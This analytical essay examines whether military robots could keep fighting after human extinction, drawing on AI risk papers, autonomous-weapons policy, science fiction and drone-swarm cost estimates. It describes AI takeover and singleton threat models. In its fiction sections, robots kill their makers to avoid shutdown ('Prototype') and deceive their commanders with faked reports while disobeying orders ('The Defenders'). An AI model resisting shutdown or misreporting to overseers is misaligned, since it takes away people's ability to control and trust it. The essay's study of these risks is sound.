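# Military robots as an existential risk, and the idea of machine war after human extinction

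## The scenario and the conditions it needs

Post-extinction machine war is a hypothetical future in which military machines keep fighting each other, or start to, after the last human dies. The machines might be drones and robot vehicles left by countries whose people destroyed one another, or weapons left behind after a pandemic killed everyone. Novelists and film-makers have told versions of this story for decades. Researchers who study human extinction and artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly not examined it, though they have written a good deal about its elements, such as weapons that choose their own targets and wars that escalate too fast for people to stop.

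### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or loss on a world scale, which people may survive. Researchers set different thresholds for the risks they study. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, are concerned with AI risks comparable to human extinction or worse. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (*AI & Society*, May 2018), count only human extinction or the end of civilization as a catastrophe, and they leave aside futures in which humanity survives with its prospects ruined. A machine war counts as post-extinction only if no humans survive, not even a few thousand people on an island.

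A military robot is an uncrewed machine built for war, whether or not people steer it. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) uses the example of a sentry gun that, once switched on, fires at anything moving in its area. The commander can still switch it off, but no human watches and reacts as quickly as the gun does. A remotely piloted drone is a military robot but not an autonomous weapon, and it has no part in the scenario because it is useless without a living pilot.

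Diplomats have argued for more than ten years over how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group on these weapons, describes them as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair explained that the agreed wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that it covers a weapon which chooses for itself within a class of targets. A machine with standing orders against a class of objects can go on finding targets after everyone is dead, while one sent against a specific formation has no targets left once that formation is gone.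 The definition is not yet part of any treaty. In November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding one, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### Two orders of events

Writers on military AI often mention machine war and human extinction together, so readers can easily lose track of which comes first.

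In one order of events, machines fight each other and humanity dies as a result. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* describes a scenario in which the United States, Russia and China each entrust command of their forces to automated systems with links to nuclear weapons. The systems make errors or detect attacks that are not happening, and the war that follows kills everyone. The article uses the term "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs set off a 10% fall before human operators could restore order. In a flash war, opposing command systems get caught in a cascade of engagements, each provoking the next. The fighting only has to last long enough to kill everyone, and it could be over in an afternoon.

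In the other order, humanity dies and the machines fight on. The extinction could have any cause, and the war could start before or after it. One war could fit both orders if it killed everyone and then continued, but each order needs its own argument. The speed that makes a flash war frightening is no reason to think that a drone fleet would still be flying a year later. If anything, a nuclear exchange that wrecked power grids and factories would make this less likely. The stakes differ too, because the fighting in a flash war is itself the existential catastrophe, while a post-extinction war cannot add to the human death toll.

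### The four conditions

For a post-extinction machine war worth the name, all of the following must hold:

1. Everyone dies.
2. Working machines remain.
3. They treat each other as enemies.
4. Neither victory, breakdown nor agreement soon ends the fighting.

Since the scenario needs all four, its probability is a product:

P(scenario) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

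The scenario therefore cannot be more likely than its least likely step, and its overall probability falls quickly even if each step is given a generous chance. As an illustration, not an estimate, a one in two chance at each of the four steps gives one in sixteen overall. The word "given" in the formula matters because events that help meet one condition can make another harder to meet. A pandemic would leave the machines intact but give them no particular reason to be at war, while a world war would give them enemies but destroy much of what they need to run.

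An AI that set out to wipe out humanity would have to meet the second condition to bring about the first. An analysis in Scientific American lists four things such an AI would need, and one is the ability to keep going without human support, since society would begin to collapse before the AI had finished. Extinction by accident or disease would not require this, and the machines' survival would then be a separate matter of chance.

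The third and fourth conditions depend on what sort of machine is left. A fixed-order weapon applies a set rule for choosing targets and cannot revise its purpose or negotiate. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an assessment of the danger from military drones, opens with a caricature of one, a short program that repeatedly finds a human and kills them. After human extinction, a machine running that program would search forever and never fire. Fixed-order weapons will fight each other only if their targeting rules include machines.

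Many targeting rules already select military objects rather than people, and humanitarian lawyers would like more of them to. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons whose target profile, the pattern that triggers an attack, represents a person. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These limits are sensible protection for living people, but the weapons they allow are the ones that could still find targets after human extinction.

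A fixed-order weapon attacks whatever is on its target list. It needs no grievance, and its orders do not lapse when its owners die. It also cannot make peace, so it fights until it runs out of targets, power or ammunition, or until a built-in limit stops it. A weapon built to the standard proposed in the *Rolling text* would stop without human action, because it would have limits on how long it may operate and how many engagements it may undertake on its own, along with mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation.

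A planning agent is a machine that models the world and chooses actions by how well they serve its goals. It might abandon its makers' conflict as pointless, or start one they never had. It might also conclude that dividing the territory would serve its goals better than fighting over it. Among planning agents, the third condition holds only if their goals actually conflict, and the fourth only if something prevents them from reaching a settlement and keeping it.

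The boundary between the two types is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a self-driving car already has a goal, subgoals and a model of its surroundings, and that it constantly revises its route. It does not change its destination, however. A weapon with that much intelligence could find inventive ways to hunt its targets, but it would still belong with the fixed-order weapons because it cannot judge whether the war is worth continuing. *Warfare* describes another type, which evaluates the merits of its own actions, and says that no such weapon exists yet.

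### Where the research literature comes closest

Turchin and Denkenberger set out to collect every AI catastrophe scenario in the literature, including "orphaned" ones that had been mentioned once and never taken up. They sort the several dozen they found by the power of the AI and by who or what causes the catastrophe. AI power roughly increases with time, so the level of power in a scenario indicates how long people have to prepare. The cause shows whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI.

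The scale of AI power has three main levels. Narrow AI is capable in one domain and includes the "robotic brains" of drones and cars. Young AI is slightly above human ability, improves itself and still has to fight for its survival. Mature AI has taken over the Earth as a "singleton", a single power with no rival, or has spread beyond it. The cases also differ in who or what acts. Humans may act by error, by malice or by taking risks for profit, or the AI itself may act. Other cases arise from a bad fit between an AI and its makers or from the interaction of many agents, and in a last group nothing acts as an agent.

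The parts of the machine-war story lie scattered across this grid:

| Event | Level of AI | Who or what brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command to a robotic army | Narrow | Humans, by error |
| Swarms of small killer drones | Narrow | Humans, by malice |
| Cold war between two AIs | Mature | Interaction of several agents |
| World-controlling AI halts | Mature | The AI, through errors and bugs |

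No single cell covers the whole sequence, because the military robots that might kill people are at the bottom of the scale of power and the wars that might follow are near the top.

Turchin and Denkenberger call war between superintelligent AIs "under-explored". They say it was neglected because most people in AI safety expected one AI to improve itself too fast to ever have a rival, while others expected several AIs to bargain so well that they would merge. The paper uses a rough calculation to argue against a lone winner. If about 100 teams are trying to build a general AI, all within two years of each other, and they succeed at even intervals, the gap between successes is about a week (730 days divided by 100), which may be too short for the leader to make its advantage decisive. The number of teams and the even spacing are both guesses, and the average gap is irrelevant if the strongest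 team happens to be half a year ahead. Still, the calculation shows that it would not take much for rivals to exist.

The wars they go on to describe could be fought with computer attacks, economic attrition or physical weapons, and could change from one form to another. Physical war would be the most dangerous for people, because its side effects, such as nuclear winter, could reach the whole surface of the Earth. An AI indifferent to human life could also hold people hostage by threatening to release a virus unless a rival that cared about humans gave way. These dangers exist only if people are alive when the war begins, so they belong to the first order of events. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect the war to end, with AIs either sharing the world peacefully or fighting until one of them, or a small group, rules it, so on their account the fourth condition fails.

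Turchin and Denkenberger's passage on a halted AI comes closer to this scenario. A singleton that runs the world might stop because of a hardware fault or a bug, or because it concludes that its goals are arbitrary. The systems under its control would then stop too. Worse, robots could keep working without central supervision and develop dangerous behavior. The paper's example is military drones, which could start wars. It also cites Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* for a related possibility, machines that evolve into a swarm. The drone example takes up only one sentence of a long paper, and it is not fully consistent with the rest of the passage. Drones cannot both stop with their controller and outlast it, so the worry can apply only to robots independent enough to run alone. Turchin and Denkenberger also don't say that humanity is extinct by then. They list brain implants among the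 systems that might fail, which suggests that some people are still alive. And they consider it improbable that a late-stage AI would halt at all. The passage meets the second condition and hints at the third, but it does not include human extinction.

Little else has been written about machine war after human extinction, and no study seems to treat it as a subject in its own right. Research on conflict between AI systems has grown since 2018, but it deals with a world that still has people in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) focuses on AI agents that act for human users. It defines conflict broadly, with war as only one case, as any outcome among parties with partly clashing interests that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the older complaint that most safety research has looked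 at a single rogue AI, and calls for more work on several AIs with conflicting goals. Maas (2023) considers how AI in defence systems could contribute to a global catastrophe, for instance through technical failure, operator error or escalation.

The closest newer text to this scenario is a story of a few paragraphs in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper classifies ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans, according to who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI. Its examples are possibilities to avoid, not forecasts. In the story, which is the example about states, robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, so countries need each other less and trade does less to keep the peace. Drones replace soldiers in their millions, and AI systems take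 over command of the drones. Governments then program red lines into the fleets, partly to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak to their own public. As the people of a country die out, "their machines are able to continue fighting".

Critch and Tsimerman's scenario covers more of the four conditions than anything in Turchin and Denkenberger. The automated economy could keep the machines supplied, and the red lines could keep them hostile without a motive, much as in a fixed-order weapon. But Critch and Tsimerman are explaining how people might die, and their scenario ends when almost everyone is dead. They do not say how long the drones would keep going or whether anything would stop them.

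## What the stories assume about machines at war without people

Science fiction writers have explored the idea of machine war much further than researchers have. Their stories are not evidence that it could happen, because the author decides what the robots do. But machines that keep fighting after their makers have gone need parts, power, an enemy and a reason not to stop. How writers supply these things, and which ones they leave out, gives some idea of which parts of the scenario are hard to explain.

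Philip K. Dick wrote two stories about robots at war for American magazines in 1953, with opposite outcomes. *Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) describes a world war in its sixth year. The Soviet Union has nearly won when the United Nations side brings in "claws", small robots with spinning blades that find people by their body heat. The automatic factories that make the claws begin to design new models on their own. These look like a wounded soldier, a small boy with a teddy bear or a young woman, and they kill people on both sides. In *The Defenders*, robots take over a war while people shelter underground, but they stop fighting as soon as the people are out of sight.

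In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship crew discovers a planet where abandoned machines have evolved. Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories, which began in 1963, are about weapons that have outlived both sides of an alien war. In "Prototype", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, two robot armies have killed their makers to prevent peace. In the video game *Nier: Automata* (2017), androids from Earth fight machines that came with an alien invasion.

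| Work | What happened to the people | What the machines want | Energy and repair | Why they are enemies | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Second Variety* | World war; some survive in bunkers and on the Moon | To find and kill people | Automatic underground factories | Rival factories, perhaps | A robot leaves for the Moon, where the last people are |
| *The Defenders* | They moved underground | To look after the Earth until people return | Robots do the upkeep; people send up supplies | They are not | Secret peace |
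| *The Invincible* | Alien visitors, long gone | Nothing beyond survival | They copy themselves | Competition | Two simple designs survive |
| *Berserker* | Two alien races, both dead | To destroy all life | Automated bases | They share one enemy, which is life | Open-ended series |
| "Prototype" | Their own robots killed them | To win the war and stay switched on | They cannot replace a vital part | Old orders | The war goes on |
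| *Nier: Automata* | Already extinct | Androids want to win back the Earth; machines want to destroy androids | Androids get new bodies | Their makers' war | Depends on the player |

### Where the people went

None of the five older works shows robots from Earth fighting each other after humanity has died out. In *Second Variety*, the American governments and what is left of their industry are on the Moon, and Major Hendricks, the officer at the center of the story, is still alive in the last line. In *The Defenders*, everyone is safe in a shelter. In the other three, it is aliens who have died out, or at least disappeared.

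There is a practical reason for this. A story needs somebody for readers to follow, and a planet with only weapons on it has nobody. Lem's story and "Prototype" therefore bring in human visitors, who arrive when the machines' war is old or over. As a result, both stories skip the changeover, the weeks in which the last people die and the machines stop receiving orders, fuel and repairs. Those weeks would be the most informative for judging whether a machine war could outlast humanity.

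*Nier: Automata* avoids the difficulty by making the androids the characters. Humanity is extinct, but the androids' commanders tell them that people are waiting on the Moon. The machines on the other side have killed the aliens who built them. Both armies have therefore outlived their makers, so the game fits the scenario better than any of the older works. The lie about the Moon also gives the androids a reason to fight. Soldiers who can think need a reason to fight for the dead, and most of the other works don't offer one.

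### Parts and power

Nearly all of these machines can repair or replace themselves for as long as the plot requires. The factories in *Second Variety*, which once made atomic projectiles, lie deep underground behind the Soviet lines. Technicians on the Moon work on the early designs, but people stay away from the factories because the claws make them too dangerous to approach. Later the claws do their own repairs. Dick never says where the factories get their metal or electricity, although most of North America and Europe is in ruins.

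The details of the robots make the gap look larger. Hendricks opens one robot's broken head and finds miniature tubes and wires as fine as hair. Making those wires requires equipment to refine the metal and draw it out, and more equipment to build the drawing machine. The claws also improve implausibly fast. They have been in use for almost a year when Hendricks meets a robot boy who talks well enough to fool him.

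*The Defenders* has a less obvious supply problem. The robots maintain the world's cities, gardens and water mains for eight years, while the human factories below send up spare parts as well as guns and ammunition. The robots destroy the weapons, but Dick doesn't say what they do with the spare parts. If they use the parts, they depend on the labor of the people they are deceiving, and the world they maintain might not last long after those people died.

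Saberhagen's berserkers have automated bases, as big as asteroids, that repair old machines and build deadlier ones. Lem's machines copy themselves. Only "Prototype" treats maintenance as a problem. Its robots are still fighting after the people who started the war have died, but they cannot build new power modules, and the old ones are wearing out. One army kidnaps B'Elanna Torres, the starship's chief engineer, and forces her to design a module that would let it make more robots. She succeeds, then learns how the robots' makers died and destroys her work. Real weapons depend on long supply chains, so they resemble these robots more than the machines in the other stories.

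### Why machines would fight machines

Machines with endless supplies still need a reason to attack each other. *Second Variety* seems to provide one in its final lines. Tasso, the young woman who has helped Hendricks, turns out to be a robot. She has used a bomb to knock out a crowd of other robots, and as a line of identical Tassos closes in on Hendricks, he notices that they all carry the same kind of bomb. He concludes that one factory designed it to destroy the other factories' robots, and he feels a little better at the thought that the robots are already arming against each other.

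The evidence for this is weaker than Hendricks thinks. Tasso told him that the varieties come from different factories and don't seem to work together, but she was lying to him about almost everything else. She also shot Klaus, who posed as a soldier but was a robot of another variety. But the robot boys and a robot wounded soldier come out of a bunker together and attack the same people. The group that finds Hendricks at the end is also mixed, with two Tassos in it, and its members don't attack each other.

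Even Tasso's use of the bomb has a second explanation. By saving Hendricks, she gets access to his hidden rocket, and through it to the people on the Moon. A robot that sacrificed a few dozen others to reach the last humans would be serving its original purpose. This does not explain why a factory designed the bomb, and Hendricks may be right about that.

Two characters argue earlier about what the claws will do once they have won. Hendricks wonders whether they are a new species that will show its real potential once there are no humans left to destroy. Rudi, a Polish soldier, says they are machines with a job. If Rudi is right, the job ends when the last human dies, and the claws have no reason to fight each other. The machine war in the last line makes sense only if Hendricks is right, and the story contains little to support him apart from the bomb.

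In remarks reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick said that the story brought out his grand theme of who is human and who only appears to be. Robots disguised as people are essential to that theme. Their conflict with each other is a closing twist, so Dick didn't need to give them a reason for it.

It is hard to explain what would keep a war between machines going. Rival animals fight over food, territory or mates, but Dick's factories appear to have all the metal and power they can use, which removes the obvious motive. If supplies were short, rivalry would make more sense, but each battle would use up more of what was scarce and the war would tend to run down.

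Self-copying machines can multiply until something runs short, however much material there is at the start. If they then run on a renewable resource, such as sunlight, they can compete for it indefinitely, as plants and animals do.

In *The Invincible*, the crew of the spaceship *Invincible* lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to a sister ship, the *Condor*. The crew finds swarms of tiny metal insects and motionless machines that look like bushes. Their best guess is that an alien ship landed there long ago, and that its machines kept copying themselves and fought "robot wars" until only these two designs were left. A single insect is almost harmless, but when threatened, the insects gather into fast-moving clouds that give off enough electromagnetic interference to wipe a person's memory, which is what happened to the *Condor*'s crew. The clouds react to threats but never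 plan an attack. The *Invincible*'s crew tries heavier and heavier weapons before accepting that it cannot win.

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves, with inherited differences that affect which copies survive. Lem's machines meet these conditions, so they can become rivals without orders, grudges or even minds. The machines that win are also very simple. Lem used the planet as a thought experiment to show that evolution need not favor the more intelligent side. He returned to the theme in the 1980s with a mock review of an imaginary book about twenty-first-century weapons.

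As an account of machine war, though, the novel has weaknesses. The fighting ended long before anyone arrived, and what remains is closer to an ecosystem than a battlefield. The robot wars are also a conjecture by characters who weren't there. The larger machines could just as well have died out because they broke down and nothing could repair them. Evolution also depends on copying that is accurate enough to produce working machines but loose enough to let changes through. Manufacturers usually reject parts that differ from the drawing. If a weapons factory kept doing this, its weapons would not evolve, at least until its inspection equipment failed, and by then the weapons might be failing too.

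### Loyalties and stop orders

Other authors make the machines enemies by giving them orders that never lapse. Saberhagen's berserkers are intelligent, but they never reconsider their aim of destroying all life, so they count as fixed-order weapons. They are also all on the same side, so their war would end if they succeeded. The "berserker hypothesis", named after the stories, is the suggestion that humans have found no alien civilizations because self-copying machines destroyed them. In one version the machines then destroy themselves, which would explain why nobody has found the machines.

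In *Second Variety* no order could stop the claws. UN soldiers wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes near, but the tab protects only its wearer, and the newer robots have a lead lining that blocks the radiation. Nobody can switch off the factories, and nobody suggests it, although the command on the Moon is still in contact with its officers on Earth. A built-in time limit, as the *Rolling text* proposes, would have stopped the claws much sooner, provided that the factories stopped as well.

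"Prototype" is more interesting on this point because its robots were going to be shut down. Two peoples, the Pralor and the Cravic, had built robot armies to fight each other. The robots killed them after they made peace and decided on the shutdown. Staying in operation is a plausible instrumental goal for a machine ordered to win a war, since it cannot win once it is switched off.

It makes less sense that the two robot armies then kept fighting each other. Both had faced the same danger and dealt with it in the same way, and with their makers dead they had nothing to gain from the war except the victory they had been ordered to win. The plot requires robots that can decide their own makers are the enemy but can't decide that the other robots are not. A machine would behave this way if its list of enemies allowed additions but no deletions. But that would be a strange thing to design on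 purpose, and the episode doesn't explain why two hostile peoples would both have done it.

### The robots that stopped fighting

*The Defenders* begins in much the same situation as *Second Variety* but ends in peace. The United States and the Soviet Union have been at war for eight years. Robots called leadys fight on the surface, while people in deep shelters make weapons for them and follow the war through films and photographs. Then American officials notice that a leady that has just come down from the supposedly poisoned surface is not radioactive. A small party goes up and finds a green valley with trees and farmhouses.

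One of the leadys explains that before the robots could continue the war, they had to work out what it was for, and they found no purpose in it except, perhaps, to satisfy human needs. People had not yet exhausted their hatred, so the leadys on both sides faked the war for them. They photograph models of ruined cities, including San Francisco, which they have actually repaired, and destroy the real weapons as fast as they arrive. The American visitors immediately start planning to use their discovery against the Soviets, but the leadys expected something like this and have already sealed the tunnels. The robots think people will be nearly ready for peace by the time they dig their way out.

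The leadys are planning agents, and none of their goals requires them to win, so they have no reason to be enemies. Human extinction would not give them one. If war only ever met a human need, it would have even less point without humans. The contrast with *Second Variety* suggests that a machine that can consider a war's purpose might be less likely to continue it than one that can only hunt.

But Dick makes peace very easy for them. The leadys on both sides reach the same conclusion at about the same time. If only the American ones had stopped, the Soviet ones could have overrun them, and sensible robots would have worried about that before disarming. Overcoming this kind of mistrust is a central problem in bargaining theory, but Dick's robots never seem to encounter it. They also start with compatible goals, since they all want to keep the world in good order for its owners and none wants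 to keep the other side's owners out. Leadys with orders to hold Europe for one government would have had a reason to fight.

The leadies keep the peace through mutiny. For eight years they ignore the order to fight and send their commanders false reports, while still obeying a built-in ban on hurting people. No army would knowingly buy a robot that might do this. Officers would choose a more obedient machine over a leady, so the robots left behind after a real war would be the more obedient kind.

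### Whether the stories affect views of real weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and news outlets often illustrate the subject with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons complain that this scares the public with fantasies. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarized for the website Good Authority.

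Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. The experiment also tested whether the label "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons. Neither the label nor the question order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this tendency, but only among the keenest fans.

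Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans fear the weapons themselves and that activists' language has little to do with it. Their experiment is good evidence about the effect of the activists' label but weaker evidence about the effect of films, because they could not control how many films people had watched before the experiment. People who already distrust machines may seek out stories in which machines go wrong. A short list of film titles is also a mild reminder, so its failure to shift opinion is weak evidence about what decades of watching might do.

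With about 500 people in each half of the sample, and opinion evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points but could easily miss one of three or four.

Other findings on the label agree with theirs. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to these weapons was strongest on the far left and far right, and was concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military. Soldiers presumably base their opinions of weapons on more than films like *The Terminator*.

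Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards. This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of viewing habits, but it tested understanding, not fear, and the robots were not weapons. More recent surveys have found that science fiction viewing predicts attitudes to artificial intelligence and gene editing, but in these surveys too it is hard to separate the effects of films from differences in who watches them.

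Fiction might also influence policy through the small number of people who campaign and negotiate. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied this by interviewing leading campaigners and observing their events. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she attributes most of the science fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers, and much less to the campaign organizations. She suggests that among people who work on the issue, a silly film reference can calm an argument that might otherwise become hostile.

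In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) points out that killer-robot fiction is varied and asks why the robot uprising became its standard image. Dick's two stories from 1953 illustrate this variety. No survey seems to have covered robots that go on fighting after everyone is dead, so the effect of these stories is unknown. The people who discuss that idea may well be unusual, though, because they are more likely than most to read science fiction, and fans were the one group in which Young and Carpenter found a strong effect. It is fine to borrow an idea from a novel, as Turchin and Denkenberger did from Lem, but a scenario can come to seem likely merely because it is familiar.

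## Whether military robots could kill everyone

A machine war after human extinction could happen only if every human died while working robots remained. The robots might do the killing themselves, help start a war in which other weapons do it, or play no part in the extinction.

### Ways it could happen

The most direct way military robots could kill everyone is by following an order to do so. No government has an obvious reason to give that order, since it would include its own people. But a robot army could receive it by mistake, from hackers, or from an AI that had taken control, and a government about to lose a war might remove its weapons' limits out of spite. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin points out that once a large enough army exists, turning it on everyone takes very little intelligence. He thinks an arms race could produce such an army without anyone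 intending this use, much as the Cold War produced far more nuclear weapons than either side needed. He estimates that the Soviet arsenal was about 100 times larger than necessary to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States, because planners expected to lose most of it to a first strike or missile defences.

A weapon could also kill people its owners never meant to harm if its rule for choosing targets is too broad. Turchin compares a drone that has lost its target to a landmine, which can injure civilians decades after a war, except that the drone can move. A bad rule does damage only where armies have sent their weapons, so to kill everyone this way, they would have to send them everywhere, including countries at peace and islands of no military interest. Simple limits would also help, such as making a drone switch off after ten hours or stay inside a fixed area.

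Robots could also cause extinction by fighting each other, if the fighting led to a nuclear war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that large-scale war could become too fast for people to control, though this might take several decades. War has no equivalent of the trading halts that stock exchanges can impose when prices move too violently. Scharre also worries about ambiguous orders. A soldier told to defend himself without starting a war can make some sense of the instruction, but Scharre is not sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

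Autonomous weapons might make wars more likely. *Position*, a paper from a 2024 machine learning conference, argues that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that starts an offensive war, which makes the war politically easier to start. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a guest post in IEEE Spectrum, also sees the danger in war itself, not in machines that want to destroy humanity for their own reasons. The robots would not have to kill many people directly if a war they made more likely turned nuclear. But a nuclear war would also destroy many robots, which counts against the idea of a machine war after human extinction.

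An unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic, would leave the robots in the best working order. The danger of drones would then be irrelevant to the first condition, because drones would not have caused the extinction. But a pandemic, like a drone attack, would be hard to spread to everyone, because some people live far from everyone else.

### What it would cost

Turchin begins with a deliberately crude model of a drone attack on the whole of humanity. He takes a world population of about 10 billion, somewhat more than are alive today, and assumes that each drone destroys itself in killing one person. Small drones with cameras cost $30 in 2018, so:

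10 billion people × $30 per drone = $300 billion

This assumes that every drone works perfectly and nobody has any defence, and it leaves out delivery. Small drones can fly for only about ten minutes, so something else would have to carry them most of the way, and Turchin expects the carriers to cost more than the drones. He concludes that the drones of 2018 posed no global threat, and asks what would have to change within about ten years.

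Turchin sets $100 billion as the most that a superpower would pay, since the largest military projects, such as a new class of nuclear submarines, cost roughly that much over several years. This leaves $10 for each drone. He allows hundreds of drones for each death at bunkers, warships and air-defended bases, but estimates that all such places would require only about a billion drones, or a tenth of the fleet.

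Turchin thinks mass production could bring the price well below $10. Using a standard cost model, he calculated that the price would fall sevenfold if production increased a thousandfold, or about 18% with each doubling. A drone that costs slightly less than $10 in bulk would then cost about $1.30, and a superpower could buy tens of billions of them within the budget.

The thousandfold increase in drone numbers is the weak point in Turchin's argument. He started from a forecast of 67 million consumer drones sold in 2021, with sales doubling every two years. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or 20 years, yet his paper says that tens of billions of small military drones could be possible in the 2020s. The forecast was probably too high as well. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) puts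 consumer sales at around five million in 2020 and cites an expected rise to 9.6 million by 2030, less than one doubling in a decade. The two forecasts may not count the same products, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A superpower could build its own factories instead of waiting for the consumer market, but it would then have to pay for the factories as well as the drones.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

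Turchin takes the usual objections to his scenario and turns each into a condition that would have to hold:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 km, possibly on carrier craft.
- They can get past defences, and they outnumber the protected targets.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, cheap robotic brains. Otherwise it comes before anyone has built the swarms.
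- Armies build the swarms and use them against civilians, which would take cheap manufacture together with an arms race or intense conflict, a cyberattack or an error of command.

He puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1%. This is his judgment rather than a calculation from the conditions, and he gives no time period. The five conditions don't narrow the estimate much. If they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 1% if each had a 40% chance, nearly 8% at 60%, and 0.03% at 20%. In practice they are not independent, since an arms race would push prices down and make armies work harder on getting past defences. Even if all five held, extinction would be possible but not certain. The figure is best read as a careful person's view that extinction this way is unlikely, though he wouldn't rule it out.

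Turchin is more worried about drones as part of a larger disaster. In a third world war, nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, biological weapons could spread to remote places, and drones would reach people in between. Each might kill people who had escaped the others. If drones alone killed nine in ten people, about 800 million would remain, and Turchin thinks humanity could survive that. But the survivors might lose technologies they needed, and a long decline could still end in extinction.

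A machine war would be unlikely to follow that slow decline. If the last people die generations after the collapse, the robots will have gone without factories and mechanics for all that time.

### The smaller question of a million deaths

Maas and colleagues ask whether drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which is a much lower threshold than extinction. They set it at one million deaths across several regions of the world, over anything from minutes to several years. Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. An influential earlier definition gave no exact number, but under it 10,000 deaths might be too few and 10 million would be enough.

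The cost estimate comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Aguirre suggests that a small armed drone could cost as little as $100. If half of the attacks fail, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million for an attack that kills 100,000 people. The first row of the table is Aguirre's estimate, and the other rows extend it at the same rates.

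| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost | Time to make them at the 2020 rate of consumer drone sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million | About two weeks |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million | About five months |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | $3.2 trillion | 3,200 years |

The total cost of killing everyone alive is more than ten times Turchin's first figure, because Aguirre's drones cost more and he assumes that half of them fail and includes the cost of delivery. It is also 32 times Turchin's limit on what a superpower would spend. Cheaper drones would lower the total, but the estimate still understates the attacker's costs because it assumes that the last person on Earth is as easy to kill as the first.

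Other weapons can already do the same damage for less. According to Maas and colleagues, a single US Minuteman III missile costs $33.5 million, or $48.5 million with three nuclear warheads, which is about as much as Aguirre's whole attack. A B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million. If it killed as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, at least 140,000, it would cost $35 per death, not counting the aircraft. The chapter also cites a 1969 United Nations study, in which attacks on civilians cost $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. But those are costs for a given area, in 1969 dollars, so they aren't directly comparable with Aguirre's $400.

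Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. The comparison leaves out the cost of developing a nuclear weapon, and drones have an advantage there because they don't need closely controlled materials such as enriched uranium. This makes them more attractive to a small state than to a nuclear power. Terrorists might want them too, but Maas and colleagues doubt that a terrorist group could kill people on a global scale, or prepare to do it without being noticed.

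A nuclear power might still build a large swarm to control territory. Turchin suggests that a state trying to rule the world would need weapons that could police territory as well as destroy it, and nuclear weapons cannot police. Armies would then have drones spread over much of the world, as they would need to be for an accidental order to kill everyone. But a state that wants to govern people has a strong reason to keep them alive, and therefore a reason to build in safeguards.

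### Drone production since the forecasts

Maas and colleagues also argue that the world does not make enough military drones for a global catastrophe. They rely on a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. At Aguirre's success rate, 2,000 drones that each carried enough ammunition to kill one person would kill 1,000 people. Larger drones could carry more weapons, but Maas and colleagues note that the supply of ammunition would then become the limit.

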